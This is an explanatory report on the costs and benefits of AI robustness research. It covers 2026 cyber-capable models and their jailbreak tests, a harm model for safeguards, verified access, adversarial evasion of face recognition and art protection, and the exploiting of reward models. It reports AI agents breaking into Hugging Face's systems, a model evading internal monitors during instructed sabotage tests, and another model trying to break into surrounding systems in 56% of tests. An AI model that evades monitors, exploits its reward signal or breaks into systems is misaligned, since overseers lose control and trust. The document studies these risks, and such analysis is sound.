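OpenAI followed its own rule two months later. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its forthcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites another reason for caution, an incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

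On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards good enough and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning.

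Because of Astra's Critical rating, OpenAI limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the safeguards also had to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions by itself. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model uses tools for a customer.

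That monitoring might miss misbehavior by Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that it was more inclined to break rules without such instructions. In one test, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

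### How hard are the safeguards to defeat?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested safeguards from both companies. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's results for an earlier OpenAI model. The other results come from the developers' own documents.

| Safeguards | Who attacked them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI experts | One universal jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied |
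| Fable 5 | AISI experts | Harmful answers to single questions within a few hours, and some steps of longer attacks after about two more days, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Fable 5 | An outside tester using 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Fable 5 | An automated attacker built by Anthropic | 5% of simple hacking tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards |
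| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Members of the public, for rewards | Two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one in about 100,000 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Trajectory Labs, a testing company | One method of completing a Firefox attack, which took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards |
| Astra | OpenAI's set of jailbreak tests | 91.5% of requests refused, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

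These results show progress within a few months, although the tests differ too much to rank the results. AISI warned that the time its experts spent on Fable 5 did not measure the model's robustness relative to others. AISI had a short testing period, had to adapt its methods, and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

The 100,000 public attempts were also a weaker test of the safeguards than they sound. Anthropic estimates that they took about 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, which is about six months of full-time work for one person. Participants could not automate their attacks on a large scale or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the safeguards blocked them. A well-funded criminal group could spend more hours under fewer restrictions.

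OpenAI's 91.5% is an average over a set of tests, and an attacker needs only one success. As a rough illustration, suppose each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals. Someone who tries ten times would then have a 59% chance of at least one success. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance would be over 99%. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI backs up the refusals with classifiers and stricter limits on accounts it considers risky. It could also be higher for an expert who learns from each failure.

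In October 2024, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether the first models able to cause large-scale harm would still be vulnerable to fairly simple jailbreaks. *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) described experiments in which doubling the computing power used for adversarial training doubled the computing power an attacker needed, but the defender was already using orders of magnitude more than the attacker. Gleave thought developers might still be able to manage this, because they had far more computing power than a nonprofit.

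The 2026 results suggest a mixed answer. Well-known jailbreaks failed against Fable 5 in the outside test, so a casual attacker who copied one from the internet would probably fail too, but experts still made progress in hours or days. Much of Fable 5's improvement came from classifiers placed around the model. Gleave's earlier experiments had included a small classifier that judged whether an answer was harmful and could have been used in the same way. He found that training classifiers on attacks made them harder to fool. Anthropic similarly trained Fable 5's cyber classifiers on attacks generated by its own automated systems.

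These safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate requests from ordinary users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) cites a false refusal rate of around 0.5% of queries for Constitutional Classifiers, the system on which Anthropic later modelled Fable 5's cyber safeguards. At Fable 5's launch, classifiers interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and some interruptions were justified.

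Fable 5 did much better on Anthropic's general test of sensitive but harmless questions. It refused 0.01% of the questions by default and 0.49% when given the instructions used in Anthropic's consumer app. However, the questions cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so they are a poor measure of the effect on the programmers and biologists whose work the new classifiers were most likely to interrupt. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Fortune (2026).

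Stronger safeguards also cost money and reduce customers' privacy. OpenAI says that monitoring Astra takes significant computing power. For Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customer traffic for 30 days to detect complex attacks, although it later offered some business customers an exemption for Fable 5.1.

### What would the developers have done without them?

The effect of better safeguards depends on whether developers would release the models without them. If capable models will reach the public anyway, each improvement in safeguards stops some cyberattacks or weapons projects that the models would otherwise have helped. But if developers would otherwise withhold the models, better safeguards can lead to their release, which exposes the public to a new danger whenever the safeguards fail. In the earlier harm model, safeguards lower the harm per deployment but may raise the number of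 deployments.

A simple calculation shows what separates the two readings. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards would cause misuse harm H, and that safeguards stop a share s of it. Let q be the probability that the developer would have released the model even without them. Expected harm is (1 − s)H with safeguards and qH without, so safeguards reduce misuse when

1 − s < q

Safeguards that stop 95% of misuse reduce expected misuse as long as the chance that the model would otherwise have been released without them was above 5%. If they stop half, that chance had to be above 50%. One successful attack can also defeat the safeguards everywhere at once. If there is a 20% chance that a universal jailbreak makes them useless, the expected share of misuse stopped falls from 95% to 76%, and the required chance of an unprotected release rises to 24%.

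For Fable 5 and Astra, q seems to have been low in the short run. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public and said it was waiting for better safeguards. OpenAI delayed Astra while it worked on its safeguards. By the companies' own accounts, the safeguards made these releases possible, which favours the second reading.

The realistic alternative to public release was probably a limited release to vetted defenders, with everyone else waiting. Public release added some risk of misuse but also let people use the models for ordinary work. The benefits of that work may be large, since more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions were not interrupted. Most users therefore had the new model's full abilities for tasks that the classifiers considered harmless.

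Developers would also have found it increasingly hard to wait. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a reason to release models that are good at hacking. The developers wrote their own rules and judge whether they have met them. If robust safeguards had proved impossible, they might have withheld the models for a few months and then decided that weaker safeguards were enough. Khlaaf and Myers West describe a similar lowering of standards in military AI.

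Competition also limits what one cautious company can achieve. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber abilities of any model. By September, OpenAI had a model, Astra, that earned a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill on which Mythos 5 had scored 78% with its safeguards off. The comparison is rough because the companies used different set-ups and OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of the test material. Still, if Anthropic alone had waited, it might have delayed public access to such abilities by only about three months.

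The first reading fits already public models much better. Anthropic's automated attacker completed 57% of its simple hacking tasks on Opus 4.8 with the usual safeguards. Giving that model stronger safeguards would prevent misuse without releasing a more dangerous one. The same research can therefore reduce harm when a developer applies it to an existing product and increase harm when the developer uses it to justify the next release.

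If safeguards fail, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can repair them or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. This limits the damage from a jailbreak that someone reports, but an attacker who keeps one secret could go on using it. Safeguards on requests and answers also don't prevent theft of the model itself. Anthropic thinks that a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt. Keeping the model from the public would not remove that danger, because the model can be stolen once it is built.

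### Wider access for verified users

Even a classifier that nobody could fool would struggle with some requests. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants to build a weapon may ask the same question, in the same words, about how antibodies recognise a virus. Refusing to answer obstructs the researcher, but answering may help the other person. Wybitul argues that resistance to jailbreaks can't resolve this dilemma, because the developer still wouldn't know who is asking or why.

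He proposes that developers verify users and grant access by subject. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each requires. Basic facts about pathogens would be open to everyone, some laboratory protocols would require an identity check, and the riskiest material would require an official biosafety certificate. When the model began an answer in a restricted category, the system would check whether the user had permission. In doubtful cases, it could allow the answer but keep a more detailed record.

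Wybitul's case is strongest for requests that models already refuse. A biologist could accept the refusal, as now, or prove their credentials and get an answer. This need not reduce safety if the proof is hard enough for malicious users to obtain. The proposal is harder to justify for questions that models currently answer, because honest users would face a new obstacle.

He estimates that the obstacle could be small. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user, and even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect about 0.85% of queries. But the burden would be uneven, since for a virologist the share could be close to 100%.

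Developers adopted parts of this approach in 2026. Anthropic gave vetted organisations access to Mythos 5 and announced separate access for selected biology researchers. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue offers similar access to cyber defenders. These schemes are much narrower than Wybitul's, which would let large numbers of individuals qualify through ordinary identity services.

Verifying someone's identity doesn't show what they will do with an answer. Criminals can steal verified accounts, and a qualified scientist can have bad intentions. Wybitul also recognises that linking names to sensitive questions creates a risk of surveillance, and that researchers in countries without the right certificates could lose access. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 available to Americans during the June suspension, but it could also have easily excluded foreign users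 whenever the government demanded it.

Access controls still depend on robust classifiers. If an unverified user can disguise a restricted request as an ordinary one, the system never asks for credentials. Wybitul suggests storing each kind of dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model that only authorised users can activate, so that anyone who avoided the check still couldn't access the knowledge. Nobody had tested this design when he proposed it.

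## Who loses when an AI system can no longer be fooled?

Anyone who relies on fooling an AI system may lose when its operator makes it robust. That includes criminals and enemy soldiers, but also protesters who hide from face recognition and artists who want to stop image generators from copying their style. In tests, however, the tools these people use already fail often, and ordinary progress in AI has defeated several of them without help from robustness research.

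### The protester and the bank robber

*Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) is the main statement of the protesters' case. It points out that a face recognition system cannot tell whether a masked person is a protester or a bank robber, so a defence that lets it identify masked robbers also lets it identify masked protesters. Security researchers call both attackers, which makes it easy to forget that some attackers have good reasons. When DARPA announced its GARD programme, it said that machine learning must be safe and "incapable of being deceived". Albert and colleagues objected that the agency had not said who the systems should be safe from, or who might be deceiving them.

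Their argument is partly about who runs these systems. Employers, landlords and police forces typically use face recognition on people with less power, who often have no say in it and no way to opt out. Clearview AI, which collects pictures of faces from the web, required people who wanted to leave its database to send a picture of their government ID. For people in this position, fooling the system may be the only way to refuse. Robustness removes that option without giving the operator any reason to treat them better.

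The logic holds for any defence that works on all inputs alike. How much the protester loses depends on whether an attempt to fool the system would have worked without the defence.

### Where the contest leads

Albert and colleagues describe how a contest over robustness could make surveillance more invasive. In their scenario, a state uses face recognition to suppress a peaceful protest.

| Protesters' move | State's response |
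|---|---|
| Cover their faces with masks | Adopts software that recognises partly hidden faces |
| Wear clothing with patterns designed to defeat the software | Hardens the software with a public toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu |
| Wear 3D-printed glasses designed to fool it | Stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk |

The scenario is invented, and its authors admit it may seem far-fetched, but researchers had already published work on each technique. The authors conclude that treating every evasion as a flaw to fix can lead to harsher surveillance.

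The state turns to iris scans, however, because the glasses work. If its face recognition had been robust from the start, it would have less need to scan irises, though it would already have identified the protesters. The escalation therefore results from both sides' moves, not from hardening alone. Each evasion gives the protesters time, which may be enough for a march but not for a movement that lasts years.

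### Attacks as audits

Albert and colleagues give two examples of attacks that let outsiders investigate a system. Membership inference can reveal whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Someone who uses it to discover that a company trained face recognition on their photograph may be able to sue. Model inversion recovers private features of a model or its data. If a bank keeps its lending model secret, model inversion may be one of the few ways to find out whether the model considers race or gender. Defences against these attacks would also block the investigations.

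This is a good objection to some security research, but it applies less to worst-case robustness. Neither attack tries to make the model give a wrong answer, so a model could resist adversarial examples and still leak its training data. The defences also protect vulnerable people. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain illness, anyone who could confirm that someone's record was in the data would learn that they had been ill. A law that gave auditors access to models would allow the investigations without exposing patients.

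### Cloaked photographs

Face cloaking is one of the best-known protective uses of adversarial examples. Before posting their photographs, users run them through a program such as Fawkes or LowKey, which makes changes that people can hardly see. Face recognition software typically converts each face into a list of numbers and identifies a new photograph by finding the stored one with the closest numbers. Cloaking shifts the numbers for the posted pictures, so when a security camera later takes an ordinary photograph of the user, the closest match should be someone else.

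In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both programs on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They repeated each test with 20 different people as the user. The user cloaked all the pictures that a company might have collected, and the software then tried to recognise the user in unaltered ones. Cloaking worked well against one ordinary recognition model, which was wrong about users 55% to 77% of the time when they had cloaked their pictures and 8% of the time when they had not.

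The researchers then considered a company that responds to cloaking. They ran the public programs on pictures of half the celebrities and trained the model to recognise each person from both the cloaked and the original versions. The model then made no more errors on cloaked users than on the average user. This is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, in which the attacker can adapt to the model, because users can't change a picture once a company has copied it.

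A company could also wait for better models. People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021, but its original version substantially increased errors only for the one model it had targeted. An update that month fooled its new target every time but failed against a model published the month before. Both the update and LowKey failed against an adapted version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Switching to the update did not protect people who had already used the original Fawkes. When half of a user's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, the update's own target model was wrong only 6% of the time.

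CLIP's role matters most for the enabling argument, because nobody had to solve worst-case robustness to defeat the cloaks. OpenAI had not designed CLIP to recognise faces, and it remained vulnerable to new adversarial examples. If all robustness research had stopped in 2020, ordinary progress in computer vision would probably have defeated the cloaks anyway.

The test may have made recognition easier than it usually is, because celebrity pictures are tidier than most and only one person at a time used cloaking. But it also favored cloaking, because the user had cloaked every picture, which few people can do. A single uncloaked picture greatly weakened the protection, and most people already have uncloaked pictures online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that cloaking may leave cautious people worse off if it persuades them to post pictures they would otherwise have kept private.

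Companies can also detect cloaking. The researchers trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. *Data Leverage* (2020), a paper on how the public can put pressure on technology companies, notes that when a company deletes deliberately misleading data, the effect is the same as if users had withheld it. Deletion from the database is close to what someone with no other pictures online wanted, but the company keeps everyone else's uncloaked pictures. Police might also treat a cloaked picture as suspicious.

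Newer programs do better in their developers' own tests. *Protego* (2025) reports that a search of one collection of faces retrieved about 72% of the relevant pictures without protection, and about 18% when Protego was applied to both the searcher's photograph and the stored pictures. In a second collection, the figure fell from 70% to 20%. These are large effects, but a picture someone posts today still has to fool the recognition software of later years.

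### Protected art

A forger can train an image generator on a few of an artist's works and produce new pictures in the same style. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth make small changes to a work that disrupt this training.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues copied the styles of five historical and five contemporary artists for *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024). For each artist, they trained an image generator on 18 protected works, had it draw ten subjects, and did the same with unprotected works. Five people then compared each pair of pictures for quality and style. They should have preferred the copy made from protected art half the time if the protection had no effect, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

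The most successful way around the protection was to add random noise to each work and then enlarge it with a standard program. The judges then preferred the copy made from protected art more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool had protected it. The method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists, so it did not depend on the generator having already learned a famous style. Glaze did poorly even when the forger did not try to get around it. Its developers' results implied that judges would prefer the copy from protected art at most 10% of the time, but the figure was 30% with a different, widely available training program.

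A rate slightly above 40% means some protection remained on average, though some artists kept much more than others. The judges were paid online workers. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to join a study that might show the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's opinions still matter because those people may buy the copies. After the researchers shared their results, Glaze's developers released a version meant to counter these methods. It can help protect new work, but not pictures that forgers have already downloaded.

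By 2026, removing protection took even less skill. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected images to off-the-shelf image generators with a request such as "Denoise this image". This removed the protection in eight case studies covering six schemes, including some meant to prevent deepfakes or to mark images with a hidden watermark. It worked better than specialised removal methods in the four case studies that included them. The researchers also tried to design two kinds of protection that could survive their method, but both failed. More capable generators removed protection more effectively, so the problem will probably get worse as generators improve.

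The forgers in these studies succeed because image generators have become good at producing clean pictures. Developers improved the generators to get better pictures, and a pause in robustness research would not stop them from continuing.

### Face paint, hats and shirts

Fooling a camera in person is different, because people can change their disguise after the operator has chosen its software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think this situation favours the person trying to hide. If any protective use of attacks keeps working, it will probably be this one, and this is also where robustness research could remove the most protection from people under surveillance.

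There is still little evidence that such disguises work. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on hats, glasses, clothing and patches designed to fool cameras. Of the six that reported how many people they tested their designs on, two used one person and none used more than ten. Newspapers and websites had nevertheless praised some of the designs, and campaigners had asked several of the team about using such methods in dangerous situations, where a protester who relied on an untested shirt could end up in prison.

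In a later, larger test, *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed striped and chevron face paint that anyone could apply, and took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing three patterns. The results were promising but weaker than in computer simulations. The patterns were very effective against convolutional networks, a long-established design for image models, but had mixed results against newer transformer models.

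Even in simulation, a pattern's success depended heavily on which face-recognition model the camera's operator used. One chevron pattern, with its colours limited to a set palette, cut the accuracy of the model it targeted to about 4%, but three other models still recognised 71%, 71% and 83% of faces. Protesters usually can't find out which model the police use.

If police keep a recording of a march, they can search it again with next year's software. A disguise that fools the software on the day of the march therefore prevents an immediate arrest but perhaps not a later one. Someone who posts a cloaked photograph has the same problem.

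Some people wear these designs mainly to make a point. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021) describes a group whose makeup is meant to trick face recognition, but whose real purpose is to protest against police use of the technology. The group could still protest this way if better software recognized them through the makeup.

### Who gains from the same defence?

*Ethical Testing in the Real World* acknowledges that better disguises would also help people evade the police. The paper accepts this drawback because it considers current state surveillance excessive and gives more weight to individual freedom than to state security. A reader who trusts their own police more could reasonably disagree.

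Vulnerable AI systems may also favour powerful attackers over weaker ones. The RAND study of attacks on military AI found that attackers need a lot of information about the system they want to fool. A hostile state can hire engineers, obtain copies of the software and test hundreds of patterns on it, while a protester has to rely on published information. The state will therefore usually be better at exploiting the same system. The theft of $77 million through a Chinese tax office's face recognition system suggests that organised criminals have similar advantages.

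Patients and road users have no comparable interest in fooling the systems they depend on. A shirt that hides its wearer from a police camera's person detector might also hide them from a self-driving car with a similar detector. The same person could want the camera to miss them but the car to detect them. For now, robustness probably benefits patients and road users only a little, because few attackers target these systems and most current defences reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The benefit would grow if attacks became common or defences reduced accuracy less.

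People under surveillance can also suffer from its mistakes. By 2023, face recognition had led to at least four wrongful arrests in the United States, all of Black men, according to *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023). Fewer errors might have spared them, but preventing mistaken matches mainly takes ordinary accuracy, not robustness to attack.

### How often does computer vision serve surveillance?

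Kalluri and colleagues found that surveillance is a common use of image research, so the protesters' losses count for more against everyone else's gains than they would if it were rare. They collected more than 19,000 papers published at the leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited those papers. They classed a patent as surveillance if it contained any word from a list. Among the papers cited by patents, 50% of those from the 1990s and 79% of those from the 2010s were cited by at least one surveillance patent.

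The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose more than fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. Most of that increase came from growth in the field's commercial use, as patents cited 3.5 times as many papers from the 2010s (2,327) as from the 1990s (664). The rest came from an increase, by a factor of about 1.6, in the share of those papers linked to surveillance.

The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. About 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents described ways to extract data about people or the places they live and work. Only one of the papers dealt solely with non-human data. Some documents concealed their focus on people by calling them "objects".

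When the study appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Trinity College Dublin listed Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that contributed most. Abeba Birhane, one of the researchers, said the findings contradict the idea that only a small part of the field is harmful. In an accompanying commentary quoted by Nature Asia, the sociologist Jathan Sadowski said the study exposed close ties between academic research and surveillance by armed forces, police and companies.

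These figures do not show that 79% of the cited research causes harm. The word list includes "pedestrian", "street", "hand", "office" and "man", so a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians would count as surveillance, and one for a medical scanner that mentions male patients might too. The researchers checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", but they define surveillance broadly, as gathering data that can be connected to people. A braking system fits that definition without threatening anyone. A patent may also cite a paper only as background.

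Other weaknesses make the figures too low. The citation database missed about a fifth of the links between papers and patents, and some patents avoid the listed words.

The study shows that watching people is a normal use of computer vision, so intended-use harm is a realistic concern for anyone who improves the technology. But the study covers the whole field without separating out robustness papers, and it can't show how many surveillance systems would go unused if they remained easy to fool. Surveillance patents spread through decades of fragile models, which suggests that many such systems would be used anyway.

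### Refusing to harden systems for abusive clients

Albert and colleagues do not ask researchers to stop working on defences. They propose rules for the companies that sell AI, based on efforts to control commercial spyware, which authoritarian governments have used against activists. Companies would:

- follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of standards for how firms should avoid and remedy abuses
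- investigate their clients and refuse those with poor human rights records
- refuse to harden a system against attack where civil liberties are at risk, such as when an authoritarian government uses face recognition on protesters
- build in obstacles to abuse, such as compulsory logs of how clients use a system and who attacks it, or an automatic shut-off when it detects misuse.

Engineers would also be expected to ask how clients will use the products they secure.

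Refusing to harden a system best fits the problem of all the proposals, because a company can improve a hospital's software without improving a secret police force's. But refusal works only if the client needs the company's help. To defeat cloaked photographs, a client needs little more than the public cloaking program and some routine training, or it can wait for a better model. The Baidu toolkit in the paper's scenario and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox are also public. Refusal would matter more for disguises worn in person, because a good defence against them is still hard to build.

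Logging attacks could backfire. A record of who tried to fool a face recognition system would give an abusive government a list of people to arrest, unless only the company or an independent auditor could read it. The automatic shut-off has the same problem the paper starts from, because software that can't tell a protester from a robber will also struggle to tell a lawful search from an abusive one.

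The authors doubt that voluntary rules are enough, because they have not stopped governments from abusing spyware. Binding rules have a mixed record. Several US cities had banned their police from using face recognition by 2020. Kalluri and colleagues report that European data protection authorities issued almost €3 billion in fines in 2022, and that regulators have often found companies such as Clearview AI in breach of the law, but they conclude that unlawful data collection remains normal.

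Refusing a government client in the United States has become riskier since 2020, as the Department of War's ban on Anthropic shows. Anthropic was restricting how the department could use its model, not declining to harden one, but a company that followed the 2020 proposals could face the same response. A refusal would have more effect if the law required every supplier to refuse, but the clients are often governments, which write the law. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also called for legislation, after finding that face cloaking could not protect people on its own.

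## What is the case for pursuing robustness research regardless?

Supporters of robustness research can accept that it can help harmful users and still argue that it does more good than harm, that the harmful uses would go ahead anyway, or that one researcher makes too little difference to matter. Their case is strongest for AI that supervises other AI and for products that already face attackers, and weakest for weapons and surveillance, which can do most of their harm when they work as intended.

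### People are already getting hurt

The simplest argument is that AI failures already harm people. RAND mentions a fatal self-driving car accident in its study of military AI, and mistaken face-recognition matches have led to wrongful arrests. If the number of such systems stays the same, every failure that researchers prevent is a gain.

However, nobody was trying to fool the car or the face-recognition systems, and adversarial training tends to make ordinary errors more common. A researcher who wanted to prevent these injuries would do better to work on how systems handle darkness, rain and pedestrians in unexpected places.

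The argument is stronger for language models that act on text written by strangers. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, a short online list, includes the danger that a jailbreak could let an outsider run commands on someone else's computer. If an assistant reads email and can also run programs, an attacker may only need to send it a message. According to the list, developers also have few internet-sized collections of text to train on, so models from different companies may share weaknesses. One successful attack could then work on many products. These systems are already in use, and attacks on them will probably become more common as people trust them with more money and equipment.

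### Would operators wait?

Armed forces use AI that makes many mistakes, and surveillance patents became more common while image models were still easy to fool. If operators will deploy fragile systems anyway, a researcher who withholds a method for making them more robust prevents little harmful use and leaves the systems just as prone to accidents.

But some companies do wait, as Anthropic's refusal over autonomous weapons and the delayed model releases of 2026 show, so the argument depends on what share of the eventual operators would have deployed without the defence. With the harm model's illustrative numbers, that share must be above half for robustness to reduce total harm when the intended use does only a little harm (M = 1), and above 87.5% when the intended use is as harmful as a failure (M = 10).

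Withholding a defence also affects who deploys AI systems. Operators who worry about failure wait, so fragile systems are deployed by those who worry least. If a careful supplier's model replaced a less reliable one in a weapon that an army was going to field anyway, fewer civilians might die by mistake. But if the careful supplier's weapon were added to the others, there would be more weapons and the benefit could disappear.

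Delay can be useful if governments use the time. Their experts now have two more years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons, and it would be easier to agree on limits before dependable weapons are in service. But researchers could not reliably provide that delay, because they publish in many countries and armed forces fund their own research.

### AI that supervises AI

Gleave and McLean (2023), in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, argue that many plans for controlling advanced AI will fail if the AI systems that supervise it are easy to fool.

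Most of these plans pair a main system, which acts in the world, with helper systems that train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare answers from the main model, and a helper called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, the training pushes the main model towards them.

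Training can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a top score to one in every thousand bad answers. A person who checks a few dozen bad answers would probably miss the error. But a training process that tries 1,000 different bad answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that earns a top score, and one that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. Training then makes the model being trained more likely to repeat that answer. The same gap between average and worst case makes image classifiers vulnerable to attack, but here the training process can exploit the errors without anyone intending harm.

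Gleave and McLean cite reward models that gave high scores to gibberish. Developers reduce this problem by penalising the model being trained for moving too far from its original behaviour, but this also limits how much it can learn. Human judges make similar mistakes. In one case, a system learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't.

The table gives the authors' own subjective ratings of how likely the main system is to exploit its helper under different safety methods.

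| Safety method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Its incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's scores | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge work they can't fully evaluate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating people, then improving the model by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
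| Auditing a model with tests or by examining its inner workings | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Greater ability may not solve the problem. A FAR.AI team trained a program to beat KataGo, an AI that plays the board game Go. Training the attacking program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo look further ahead before each move defeated the team's first attack. But a later attack still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, thousands of times as many as it needs to outplay people.

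Gleave and McLean estimate a 20% chance that researchers will solve robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They give a 45% chance that researchers will solve it later and a 35% chance that they never will. A solution here requires only that nobody can exploit the systems in practice to cause a catastrophe. On their estimate, AI helpers will probably still be vulnerable when transformative AI arrives and people most need to rely on them.

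Some people doubt that a reward model has to be robust. If people keep checking the main model's latest answers, they can mark down the ones that exploit an error, and the reward model can learn from the correction. It then only has to be right about answers the main model currently gives, and poor robustness means that developers need more human feedback. This seems to describe current practice fairly well. But this approach may stop working if each correction fixes only one error out of a vast number. Adversarial training also corrects errors repeatedly, and image models remain vulnerable after it. The approach may also fail if an answer fools the people checking it.

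More awkwardly for supporters of robustness research, Gleave and McLean call robustness a crowded field with modest progress and are more enthusiastic about safety methods that still work when the helpers have weaknesses. For example, a developer could stop the main system from sending test questions to its helpers, or use several different kinds of helper so that one trick is unlikely to fool them all. After fixing a reward model, the developer could also return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it, so that it keeps nothing it learned from exploiting the old reward model.

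They still think a lasting solution to robustness is possible, and compare the search for one to the history of encryption. For decades, code-breakers kept defeating new codes. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999. Experts still consider its successor, from 2001, secure in practice.

The FAR.AI case supports some robustness research much more than the rest. Gleave and McLean worry most about helper systems, such as reward models and monitors, and say that a main system with good aims need not be dangerous just because outsiders can fool it. A researcher who agrees could work on those helpers instead of image classifiers. That work has an immediate use, since Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. It would be less useful to a police force looking for masked protesters, unless the methods also worked on other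 kinds of systems. Better monitors could still lead developers to release more dangerous models, as better safeguards did in 2026.

### How much difference does one researcher make?

A researcher may feel that the question hardly matters because one more paper will barely change what armies and companies do. In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, gave a rough estimate for a related question in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. If 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them cared whether their work also made AI more capable, he would expect them to speed up AI progress by less than 1%. In a field of 10,000 people, that is less than 0.001% per safety researcher.

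He thought that adding 10% more people working directly on capability would speed progress up by only about 3%, partly because computing power matters so much. He called this a rough guess and advised looking at the facts of each case. The estimate also covers AI development as a whole, so it is weak evidence about a single use such as target recognition, where far fewer people work and one good method might matter more.

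Research that has little effect on deployment may also have little effect on accidents, so the small effect on deployment does not justify the research by itself. If another group would have published the same defence six months later, the researcher brings forward both safer cars and better weapons by six months, and deserves little credit or blame for either.

Averages can also hide a few projects with very large effects. In the same discussion, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, cited the OpenAI alignment team's work on InstructGPT, a language model trained with human feedback to follow instructions. He believed this work had brought ChatGPT forward considerably, which made Google compete harder and drew billions of dollars into the race to build more powerful AI. Christiano blamed the way OpenAI released ChatGPT, free and to everyone. He noted that Anthropic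 had trained a very similar assistant long before and used it for research without publicity.

Both may be right, since the research made the product possible and the company chose how to launch it. A researcher can't assume their work won't matter, especially if they are close to a general defence that takes little compute and doesn't reduce accuracy. Such a defence would prevent the most accidents and also be the most useful to an army.

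### Commercial value and general capability

Many safety researchers try to avoid work that makes AI more capable in general, because they fear that more capable AI will arrive before anyone can control it. Work on robustness to attack looks attractive by this standard, since making a model more robust often makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Hendrycks wrote that most research on adversarial robustness has no side effects on general capability. Christiano replied that this was true of some forms of the research, but that unreliability was "a major blocker to many applications". He argued that any research that made practical systems more robust would therefore have a side effect, because it would make AI products more valuable.

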